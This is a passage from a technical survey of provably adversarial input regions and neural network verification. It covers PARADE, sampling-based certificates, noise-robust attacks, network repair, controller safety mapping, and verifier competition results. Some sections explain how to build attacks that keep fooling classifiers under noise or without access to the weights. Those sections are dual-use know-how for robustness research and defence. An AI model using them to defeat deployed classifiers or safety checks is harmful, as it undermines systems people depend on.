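The comparison with PREMAP, which proves its regions, used control networks. The coverage target was 90% for the aircraft task Dubinsrejoin and 75% for Lunarlander. Both sampling methods had a purity target of 99.5%. RF-ProVe also had a confidence target of 99.9%, and meeting both targets takes 1,379 samples per box.

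| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Measured impurity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |

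On Dubinsrejoin, RF-ProVe covered more than PREMAP with about a seventh of the regions and a tenth of the time, but with an impurity of 0.3%. Without the new samples in step 3, RF-ProVe returned 308 boxes and the impurity rose to 3.4%.

The guarantees have some gaps. RF-ProVe accepts a leaf without new samples if the leaf already contains enough training points. Those points aren't an independent test, because the tree placed its cuts to keep the leaf pure. The confidence also applies to each box separately, so if 200 candidates are just below the required purity, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%.

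A theorem about coverage relies on a less realistic assumption, that the training sample puts enough points into every small cell of the input space. With eight inputs and cells 1/32 wide, this would take more than 10^15 samples, far more than the 20,000 used. The 90% figure is therefore an ordinary estimate from test points, as it is for PREMAP.

RF-ProVe's experiments leave out images because, according to the paper, pixel regions are less meaningful for safety analysis. Images would also be technically difficult. With at most five cuts, a box limits at most five of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and the others can vary over the whole perturbation set. Such a box is nearly pure only if those few pixels almost determine the network's output. If adversarial inputs are rarer than one in a million, 20,000 training points will usually contain none for the trees to learn from, a problem PARADE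 avoids by starting from attacks.

### Attacks with a guaranteed success rate

Uniform sampling from a box is one case of a more general idea. An attacker can choose any noise distribution, such as Gaussian noise around an altered image, and ask how often a draw from it fools the network. Hong and colleagues proposed certifiable attacks of this kind in 2024. The attacker queries the network on noisy copies, computes a lower bound on the success probability, and keeps the distribution if the bound is high enough.

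The sample-size rule also applies here. If 1,000 out of 1,000 randomly drawn noisy copies fool the network, we can be 99% confident that at least 99.5% of all such copies do. The attacker can then send new copies without testing each one first, and doesn't need to know the network's weights. But the guarantee covers the distribution as a whole, so any particular copy may fail.

### What a high average can hide

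The strongest evidence for insisting on proof is an experiment in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, to search for large boxes of rotation, scaling and shear settings. They accepted a box if at least 90% of the sampled settings fooled the network. On the larger MNIST network, this method produced 24 regions, while PARADE found and proved 44. On average, 95.5% of the samples in a region were adversarial.

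In each region, they then sampled a small box at the corner closest to the unaltered image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 regions, less than half of this box was adversarial. In nine, none of the samples were adversarial. The box contains the region's mildest changes, which are the most useful to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, so the high average makes the attack look stronger than it is.

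The two results are compatible because the corner is small. With three parameters, it takes up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the region, so it hardly affects the average. A stricter sampling test could miss it too. Suppose a region is adversarial everywhere except in that corner. Its purity is 99.9%, which satisfies a requirement of 99.5%, and there is a 40% chance that none of 919 samples lands in the corner.

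With 4,603 samples, the chance of missing the corner drops to 1%, so more sampling solves the problem in three dimensions. But in a box with 784 varying pixels, a corner with sides a tenth as long as the box's takes up 10^−784 of the volume, which is too small for any feasible number of uniform samples to reach. A milder form of this problem occurred with the 2020 version of PARADE, when 100,000 uniform samples from one MNIST box missed all the counterexamples. By the sample-size rule, that box was at least 99.995% pure with 99% confidence, but it still wasn't a symbolic adversarial example.

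### When a proportion is enough

But many questions are about proportions, which sampling can estimate. Baluta and colleagues give the example of safety standards for self-driving cars, which could set a maximum failure rate for the vision system. If a camera's angle varies at random, failures confined to angles that come up one time in a thousand affect at most one image in a thousand. An attacker who draws inputs from a region that is 99.7% adversarial will almost always get one that fools the network, and can check each input with a single query.

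This reply depends on sampling from the right distribution. A purity of 99.7% under uniform sampling is weak evidence of how well the attack works on a camera that spends most of its time at the mild end of the range, where the PARADE experiment found the attack's failures. We would have to sample from the positions the camera actually takes, and repeat the test if they changed. If an opponent chooses the input, no fixed distribution is appropriate, and we need a statement about every point.

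For networks that a verifier can't handle, a sampled guarantee is the only kind available. For smaller networks, sampling and verification work well together, because a single correctly classified sample refutes a proposed region. Running the network on 919 random points takes little time compared with the minutes that PARADE needs, so it makes sense to sample a box first and run the verifier only if every point is adversarial.

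## What can be done with an adversarial region once it is found?

The centre of an adversarial region can serve as an attack that still works when noise is added, and the widths of the region's sides may indicate which inputs the failure depends on. Related methods use whole regions to correct a network's mistakes or to measure how often a controller breaks a safety rule. Other uses, such as training on the regions PARADE finds, are still only proposals.

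### Attacks that survive noise

Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network assigns most often. The noise on each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the same class, and p is above one half, a theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives that class to every image within a distance of

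R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.15, a share of 90% gives R = 0.19, and a share of 99% gives R = 0.35.

Defenders use R to show that a correct answer is stable. Dimitrov and colleagues computed it around adversarial images instead, as a measure of how strong an attack is. They took the centre of each PARADE box and compared it with the centre of a uniformly shrunk box and with single attacks. PARADE's strength counts as 1:

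| Network | Centre of uniformly shrunk box | Single attacks, average | Single attacks, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8×200 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

For example, if 99% of the noisy copies of PARADE's image fool the network, a relative strength of 0.48 corresponds to 87% of copies fooling it, and 0.16 to 65%.

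The design favours PARADE in two ways. Dimitrov and colleagues chose the σ that made PARADE's attacks strongest and used it for the single attacks too, because tuning it for each of those would have taken too much computation. They also left out images they considered robust, meaning those where the attack had to go more than a third further than the distance within which smoothing guarantees the right answer. All the attacks targeted the unsmoothed network, so the experiment doesn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and attacks the smoothed classifier directly. Still, even the 95th percentile of the single attacks is well below PARADE on all five networks, so the choice of σ would have to matter a lot to reverse the result.

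It is less clear why the centres do so well, because the proof covers only the box and adding noise almost always moves the image outside it. If each of 784 pixels can vary by 0.045 in either direction and σ is 0.15, a noisy pixel stays inside its interval 24% of the time, so all of them do with a probability of about 10^−492. Dimitrov and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples are unusually dense around PARADE's regions. If they are right, the average of the original attacks might work as well as the centre of a proved box, but the experiment doesn't compare them.

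The 2020 version of the paper also suggested that the regions could produce attacks that work in front of a camera, since they allow for sensor noise and changes in lighting, but none of the 2022 experiments used a camera.

Another suggestion from 2020 was to use the regions as a filter that flags any incoming image inside a known region. The check is quick, with at most 1,568 comparisons for an MNIST image, and it would raise no false alarms as long as the perturbation set contains only images that should keep their label. But it would miss any attack outside the stored regions, which cover a negligible share of the perturbation set around a single image. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a different kind of monitor, which looks for patterns among the network's internal units and uses them at run time to flag inputs that are probably poisoned and to guess their correct labels.

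### Which pixels the failure depends on

Dimitrov and colleagues use the interval widths to show which pixels matter. In their example, the MNIST ConvBig network classifies a handwritten 5 as a 3, and PARADE's box around it contains 10^284 images. The pixels with the widest intervals are all part of the digit. Most background pixels near the edge of the image also have fairly wide intervals, while those closer to the digit have a mix of narrow and medium ones.

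Part of this pattern may come from the limits on brightness. With ε = 0.05, a grey pixel can take 25 values, but a black one can take only 13 because it can't get darker. So a background pixel whose range is only moderately wide may already cover every value it is permitted. Dividing each width by the width of the permitted range would remove this effect.

The widths also depend on which box the algorithm finds. In the toy network, PARADE's rule for pixel changes leaves x1 free and freezes x2, although other adversarial boxes let both vary. PARADE freezes a pixel because it had a large coefficient in the verifier's bound, and the network may well still make the same mistake if that pixel changes. The paper doesn't test whether seeing these pictures helps people predict a network's mistakes, which would be useful to know.

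Björklund and colleagues include explanation among the case studies for PREMAP2. They say preimage approximation can highlight important parts of an input and complement existing techniques.

### Regions that people want to reach

If a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that the model would have accepted. This is mathematically the same as an adversarial example, except that the applicant wants the decision to change. A single such input may be of little use, because the applicant might not be able to match it exactly.

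Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, therefore compute a whole region of counterfactuals, from which the applicant can choose. Suppose the toy network decides on loans, x1 and x2 are an applicant's income and savings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the "wrong" class now means "approved". An applicant at (0.5, 0.25) would reach the approved region at (0.5, 0.5) by raising savings by 0.25. But that point is on the boundary, so any shortfall leads to another refusal. If income and savings may each turn out 0.1 higher or lower than planned, the nearest safe target is (0.6, 0.6), which requires raising income by 0.1 and savings by 0.35.

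Maragno and colleagues look for a region as close as possible to the original input, whereas PARADE looks for a large region anywhere in the perturbation set. They prove that their iterative method converges for decision trees, ensembles of trees and neural networks, and in their experiments it found globally optimal solutions. PARADE gives no such guarantee about the size of its boxes.

### Repairing a network on a whole region

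A repair changes a network so that it gives the right answer on a region where it used to fail. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, reduce repairing a region to repairing a finite number of points. They cut the region into pieces on which the network is linear. If the outputs meet a set of linear conditions at the corners of a piece, they meet them everywhere on that piece.

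We can use this to repair the toy network on the box with x1 from 1/2 to 1 and x2 from 3/4 to 1. The line x1 = x2 cuts the box into two pieces with five distinct corners in total. Suppose we can change the output weights and add a constant, so that the margin becomes g = a·h1 − b·h2 + c, where a = b = 1 and c = 0 in the original network. At every corner, the condition g ≤ 0 is a linear inequality in a, b and c. The strictest is the one at (1, 1), which requires a + c ≤ 0. The solution that minimizes the largest change to any of the three numbers is a = 1/2 and c = −1/2, with b unchanged.

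| Corner | h1 | h2 | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 3/4) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| (1/2, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| (3/4, 3/4) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 3/4) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −3/8 |

The network now classifies the entire box correctly, and in this case the rest of the square too. But the repair also affects inputs outside the square. At (0.5, 1.2), the margin drops from 0.7 to −0.15. If the target class was the correct answer there, we have introduced a new mistake.

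Changing the weights of an earlier layer is harder, because it moves the lines where units switch, and the corners move with them. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. The first copy determines which units are on. The second uses those on/off settings to compute the output, and the repair changes only the second copy. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer, so a linear program can find the smallest repair in that layer or prove that there is none.

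They tried this on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which violated a safety rule. The rule covers a five-dimensional region, but for a network of this size they could compute the linear pieces only in two dimensions. They therefore repaired ten flat slices through the region, with more than 150,000 corners in total. This took 21 seconds, and the network then obeyed the rule at every point of the slices, but there is no guarantee for the rest of the region.

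Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leave the network as it is and add a small patch for each faulty linear piece. If p(x) is the linear correction that the piece needs, the patch adds

ReLU(p(x) + K·s(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·s(x) − K)

to the output. The function s is 1 on the piece and falls to 0 within a narrow border around it, and K is at least as large as any value of |p|. On the piece, the K terms cancel and the patch equals p(x). Beyond the border, both ReLUs are off and the patch adds nothing.

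On a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, this method, called REASSURE, repaired all 87 faulty pieces in 2.5 seconds. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, while the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur reduced it to 85.6%. The patches added an average of 66 parameters per piece, or about 5,700 in total, nearly twice as many as the original network had.

Such local patches correct very little outside the pieces they cover. On an MNIST network with 98.0% accuracy, Fu and Li repaired 10, 20, 50 and 100 of the 10,000 test images, all of them misclassified, and accuracy rose to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The repaired images account for the entire gain. The linear pieces around them contain infinitely many inputs, but apparently hardly any other misclassified test images.

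A PARADE box would be a natural starting point for a repair, since the network is wrong on every input in it. But a box with hundreds of dimensions may cross an enormous number of the network's linear pieces, and neither paper includes such a repair.

Later work avoids listing the pieces by using a verifier's bounds. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, want a network to treat people alike if they differ only in attributes such as gender or age. For each person in a repair set, they bound the network's internal features over all such variations and train the network to narrow those bounds. A solver then adjusts the last layer until the decision is provably the same for every variation. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes how to repair the safety proof rather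 than the controller. Where the proof fails on a box of states, the method refits the last layer of the network that encodes the proof.

Guarantees for larger models tend to be weaker. *WARP* (2026) extends provable repair to transformers for language tasks, but guarantees the result only for the individual samples in the repair set. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) changes or switches off internal units that behave differently under attack. In tests, this improved accuracy under attack by 55% on average, but the method gives no proof for a whole region.

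In theory, repair is at least as hard as verification, because it requires finding weights that work for all inputs. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, if the new weights come from a finite grid. Repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round them afterwards, according to the same paper, so the rounded network needs a new proof.

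### Mapping the unsafe inputs of a controller

A controller is a network that chooses actions, such as a robot's movements. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) looks for inputs on which a controller breaks a rule such as "don't move towards an obstacle next to you". The paper's tool, ProVe, splits the input range into provably safe and unsafe boxes. It works much like the exact counting method of Marzari and colleagues, but stops splitting at a minimum box size. Corsi and colleagues define the adversarial rate as the total share of the input range that the unsafe boxes cover.

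They trained controllers with two learning algorithms, PPO and TD3, on a simple grid world with eight inputs and on robot navigation with 17. They then started the controllers close to the unsafe inputs and counted collisions. The ranges cover four or five training runs each:

| Task | Adversarial rate | Collisions in ordinary tests | Collisions when starting near unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
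| Grid world, PPO | 0.05–0.09% | 0% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Navigation, PPO | 0.8–2.8% | 1–2% | 17–23% |
| Navigation, TD3 | 1.0–6.5% | 1–2% | 12–34% |

In the grid world, each controller had taken about 120,000 actions in the ordinary tests without a collision. The tests probably missed the unsafe inputs because a trained controller seldom gets into those situations. Corsi and colleagues conclude that verification can find adversarial inputs that random testing can't, but randomly sampling the whole input range should have found these too. At a rate of 0.05%, about 60 of 120,000 inputs drawn evenly from that range would be unsafe.

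Knowing one controller's unsafe regions doesn't help predict where another will fail. When Corsi and colleagues started four navigation controllers near the unsafe inputs of a fifth, only 1 to 3% of the runs ended in a collision, about the same rate as in ordinary tests. Larger networks tended to have higher rates. In navigation, the average rose from 1.7% with two layers of 32 units to 4.6% with six layers of 256, although results for the smaller networks varied widely.

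### Training on regions instead of points

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. The 2020 version of PARADE suggested using entire regions for this, but no published experiment appears to have compared training on such regions with training on single attacks. The closest evidence, from research on repairing networks, is mixed.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their repair of the ten aircraft slices with fine-tuning, which means continuing to train on points sampled from the slices. They checked the results on 5,466 other inputs that the network had got wrong and on 5,466 that it had got right:

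| Method | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair | 5,176 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 5,250 | 650 |
| Fine-tuning, one of the last two layers | 5,466 | fewer than 55 |

Repairing the region caused no new mistakes, but fine-tuning a single layer corrected more of the old ones. Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage, because the network had been wrong on only three of the points sampled for it. Another test repaired an MNIST network along 100 lines, each from a clean image to a foggy version of it. Repairing one layer raised accuracy on foggy images by 43 percentage points and lowered it on clean ones by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning gained 60 points on foggy images and lost 3.2 on clean ones, but with a higher learning rate it gained 38 and lost 31.

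The fairness results favour regions more clearly. Ma and colleagues removed 96% of the unfairness across the full datasets on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. They attribute the difference to their method covering every variation of a person, whereas earlier methods learn from sampled pairs. Their method also differs from the earlier ones in other ways, so the regions may not account for all of the improvement.

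Training also changes where the failures are. Corsi and colleagues mapped the unsafe inputs of their grid-world controllers at several points late in training, and found that the unsafe areas moved unpredictably even though performance had levelled off. They warn that retraining near known unsafe inputs may just move the failures elsewhere. A training method based on PARADE would therefore have to keep finding new regions. Each region took an average of 404 seconds to find for the largest network, so finding one for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take about 234 days on the server used in the 2022 experiments.

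## What limits the size of network these methods can handle?

For image networks, the main limit is how loose the verifier's bounds become, which the number of neurons predicts poorly. In the 2022 experiments, PARADE had trouble getting started on an MNIST network with 1,610 neurons but not on a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464. The training method, the size of the region and the number of inputs that can vary all make a large difference. Language models add another obstacle because their inputs are words, which don't vary continuously.

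### How the error builds up

If the input z of an unstable ReLU ranges from l to u, the upper line of the linear relaxation is furthest from the ReLU's graph at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). For a range from −1 to 1, the gap is 1/2. If a layer has 200 such units and each affects the margin with a weight of 0.1, the gaps can lower the verifier's bound by up to 200 × 1/2 × 0.1 = 10, even if no input lowers the margin by nearly that much.

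Depth makes this worse, because gaps in one layer widen the ranges the verifier computes for the next, which makes the gaps there larger. If each layer doubled the gap, eight layers would multiply it by 256. This probably explains why PARADE's starting boxes on two of the MNIST networks had certification errors above 1,000. The larger CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained and had a much smaller ε, so fewer of its ReLUs may have been able to switch between active and inactive.

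The way a network is written also matters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool called Relusplitter that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. For example, if z ranges from 1 to 3, ReLU(z) is always on and the verifier can treat it exactly. But z also equals

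2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of these ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, the relaxation of this version allows values up to 2.5. The adversarial inputs are the same as before, but they have become harder to prove adversarial.

Choosing better slopes for the lines helps only up to a point. In 2019, Salman and colleagues computed the tightest bounds that any method can get by relaxing each neuron separately. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, these bounds closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could refute. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

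The maximum of two inputs, x1 and x2, shows where the barrier comes from. It equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and is never above 1 on the unit square. The relaxation replaces the ReLU with (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network computing this function lets a neuron-by-neuron relaxation find the exact range on every box, so rewriting the network can't fully solve the problem. Verification can still succeed, because a proof needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, not an exact one.

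Verifiers get past the barrier by relaxing several neurons jointly or by splitting. In the example, splitting along x1 = x2 gives the correct maximum of 1 on both sides. In the 2026 competition, 139 of the 186 queries on ACAS Xu, a set of small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, were true statements. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that combines PGD with linear relaxation and never splits, proved 54 of them. Five verifiers that split proved all 139 within about two minutes per query.

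The effect of width is less consistent. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks with certified training, a way of training that makes proofs easier. For each network, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to decide whether the network was robust on each of 10,000 test images:

| Dataset and ε | Undecided, standard width | Undecided, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
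| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the network roughly doubled the undecided share in two cases and left it unchanged in the third.

### How far verifiers had got by 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the verifiers on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* had eight teams, and the 2026 report lists 13 verifiers. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, either proved the statement or found a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

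A success rate of 94% sounds as if the problem were nearly solved, but many of the queries involve small networks or few inputs. The results on individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Queries | Settled by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
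| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier can split the input range. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which have far fewer parameters but 3,072 inputs, the best verifier left 40 queries unresolved. That benchmark excludes images that a single pass of CROWN could verify, so the verifiers would do better on a random selection. The hardest benchmark in the published breakdown uses the six networks in the previous table that had certified training. It has 60 queries, including 36 chosen because they took more than 100 seconds or timed out in earlier tests, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

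The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The competition has included it since 2022, with 18 queries that let anywhere from one pixel to all of them vary. A proof for one pixel is little evidence that a verifier can handle a box in which the whole image varies.

The vision transformers in the competition's image-classification benchmark are tiny. They have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and reach about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one type of layer to make verification easier. Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because attention multiplies a great many pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y range from 0 to 1, the usual linear bounds on their product at x = y = 1/2 are 0 and 1/2,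 while the true value is 1/4.

### Has PARADE gained from better verifiers?

In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2022), Dimitrov and colleagues wrote that PARADE couldn't handle ImageNet because the verifiers it relied on didn't scale that far, and predicted that the method would benefit directly from progress in verification. The other parts of PARADE shouldn't be an obstacle. Attacks easily find adversarial ImageNet photographs, and one can shrink a pixel box by narrowing the sides with the largest coefficients first, which for 150,528 inputs mainly requires sorting a list.

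But PARADE can't use all of the progress in its current form, because it needs one linear bound L for the whole box to decide where to cut. The best verifiers get much of their strength from splitting, which produces a separate bound for each part. One could use an ordinary bound to choose the cuts and a splitting verifier to decide when the box is small enough. In the toy network, this could increase the area of the final box from about 0.18 to at most 0.25, the area of the largest adversarial box.

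The prediction is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have tried this combination or found a symbolic adversarial example for a network of ImageNet size. Verification research also still relies mostly on small images. For example, the 25-fold and 80-fold speedups that Zhang and colleagues reported for Oliva come from 690 queries on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

### Training networks that are easier to analyse

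Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. At each step, it computes interval bounds for the altered versions of a training image and adjusts the weights to improve the worst possible margin. Interval bounds are the loosest kind, but training with tighter linear relaxations usually gives worse results. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, earlier researchers attributed this to tighter relaxations making the loss less smooth.

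That paper compares networks of the same architecture trained in two ways. The "teacher" had only adversarial training. The "student" learned to match the teacher's answers on attacked images while also keeping its interval bounds tight:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
| | student | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
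| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| | student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The "about 0%" figures come from only ten images per teacher, and the verifier could not prove any of them robust within 1,000 seconds. With so few images, the true share could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The difference is still large, and network size can't explain it, because teacher and student have the same number of neurons.

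Certified training reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the larger ε, the student misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered images. Certified training also doesn't show where an existing network fails, since it produces a different network with different failures. But it probably helped PARADE, whose experiments with rotations and scalings used networks trained with DiffAI, an early form of certified training.

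Networks with the same architecture and training method can still differ greatly. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. All had about 99.5% accuracy. At ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN proved an average of 54.3% of 100 test images robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The count leaves out robust images that the verifier couldn't prove robust within five minutes, so some of the variation may come from how hard each network is to verify rather than how robust it is. Either way, results from running PARADE on one network per architecture, as in the 2022 experiments, may not hold for other networks of the same architecture.

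### Failures that the attack doesn't find

A better verifier would not help PARADE where the attack finds nothing, because PARADE only searches the box around known adversarial examples. The competition results indicate roughly how often attacks miss failures. On ACAS Xu, 47 of the 186 statements were false. SuperSimple's PGD search found counterexamples to 38 of these, and five other verifiers found counterexamples to all 47. On the CORA image classifiers, the same search found 126 of the 127 known counterexamples, and on the CIFAR-100 networks it found all 33.

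So gradient attacks seem to miss few of the failures that verifiers can find on images, though there may be others among the undecided queries. An attack that finds one adversarial example for an image could also miss a second patch of adversarial inputs, and counts of solved queries wouldn't show this.

SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the competition, includes networks built so that attacks rarely find their failures, in order to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe. PARADE might not get a starting box on such a network. INVPROP could supply one without using attacks, but on a large network its enclosure may be little smaller than the perturbation set.

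### Rounding errors and bugs

Rounding is one reason a proof can be wrong about the network people actually run. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 0.00000001 rounds to 1, so a network that adds 1 to an input and later subtracts it can turn a tiny positive margin into zero. A point that the verifier has proved adversarial would then produce a tie.

The competition changed its rules because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted input range, so one verifier could prove a statement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to be exactly within the range. If the network's output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the result couldn't count as evidence against another verifier's proof. This allowance suggests requiring symbolic adversarial examples to have a margin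 comfortably above the expected rounding error.

Several verifiers also gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. This happened once for α,β-CROWN, 58 times for nnenum and 94 times for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 such results, and its developer attributes the poor performance partly to a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. Le and Cao cite a separate benchmark for rounding errors, where 3% of the verifiers' answers were wrong.

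Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that a bug can be badly misleading. They examined a program by Leino and colleagues that bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change with the input. If this rate is at most K and the top score leads every other by more than K·ε, no input change of size ε can alter the answer.

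Halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves a ReLU network's output essentially unchanged. But after Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to an ordinary MNIST network, the program computed values of K that were far too small. It reported that the network was correct and robust on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

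They found two more faults. The program certified any input whose scores were all equal, although the slightest change can break a tie. When weights were extremely small, rounding made K exactly zero. Their replacement uses exact fractions, and they proved its code correct in the verification language Dafny, but they acknowledge that some rounding issues remain.

Correct verification software can still analyse the wrong network, because researchers usually train a network in one program and export it to another format for verification. George and colleagues point out that the exported version may handle padding or data types differently, or leave out steps that the export didn't record. TorchLean avoids this by using one definition of the network for both running and verifying it. It can also run fast code for graphics processors, but it doesn't prove that external code correct.

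An easy partial check of an adversarial region is to draw random points from it and run them through the network in its final form, on the hardware where people will use it. If the network gives the right answer for any of these points, something is wrong.

### Why boxes don't suit language

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. We can draw a box around an embedding, but almost none of the points in the box are embeddings of tokens. A proof about the box may therefore cover no text other than the original.

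A larger box, by contrast, may include points that don't fool the model. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "film" at (0, 1) and "movie" at (1, 0). The smallest box that contains both is the unit square, which would also contain "book" if its embedding were (0.8, 0.9). If the model made the same mistake with "film" and "movie" but not with "book", or not at some point in the square that matches no word, the proof would fail even though both of the texts we care about are adversarial.

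A more natural way to define a region for text is to list the permitted words at each position. With four options at each of five positions, there are 1,024 texts, few enough to run the model on all of them. Doing so amounts to a proof if the model is deterministic. With 20 positions, there are about a trillion texts, so a verifier is needed.

Jia and colleagues (2019) used interval bounds to prove that small text classifiers give the right answer for every combination of permitted word substitutions. They put a box around the embeddings of each word's substitutes and computed the range of the output. With certified training, their models kept 75% accuracy on film reviews when an attack chose the substitutions. The same calculation could prove that a whole family of sentences is misclassified if we replaced the correct class with a wrong one. As with images, the boxes include many points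 that aren't real inputs, so the bounds can be too loose.

The 2026 competition included a more recent benchmark, safeNLP. Its two small classifiers detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers made many variants of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A separate model turned each variant into an embedding, which the designers reduced to 30 numbers. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box around the variants.

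The proof covers only the classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 units, and not the much larger model that produces the embeddings, so the embedding of a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. Research on larger models is at an early stage. In 2026 Duong, Le and Nguyen, who work on NeuralSAT, posted a paper on ZonoGPT, a method that aims to verify large GPT models.

No one appears to have published a proved adversarial region for a large language model, though one could trivially be found by testing every text in a small list. Errors are also harder to define than for an image classifier, which is wrong if it picks the wrong class. A language model writes free text, and it usually takes a person or another model to judge whether an answer is harmful or false, so a proof would have to cover that judgement too.

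### Certificates for families of prompts

Since 2024, Gagandeep Singh, a co-author of PARADE, has worked with Isha Chaudhary and others on sampling-based certificates for language models. One of their methods, LLMCert-B, measures bias. It starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and adds text drawn at random from a specified distribution. It samples many such sets, checks the model's answers for bias, and computes a confidence interval for the share of unbiased results. Related work applies the same approach to questions that test a model's understanding of facts.

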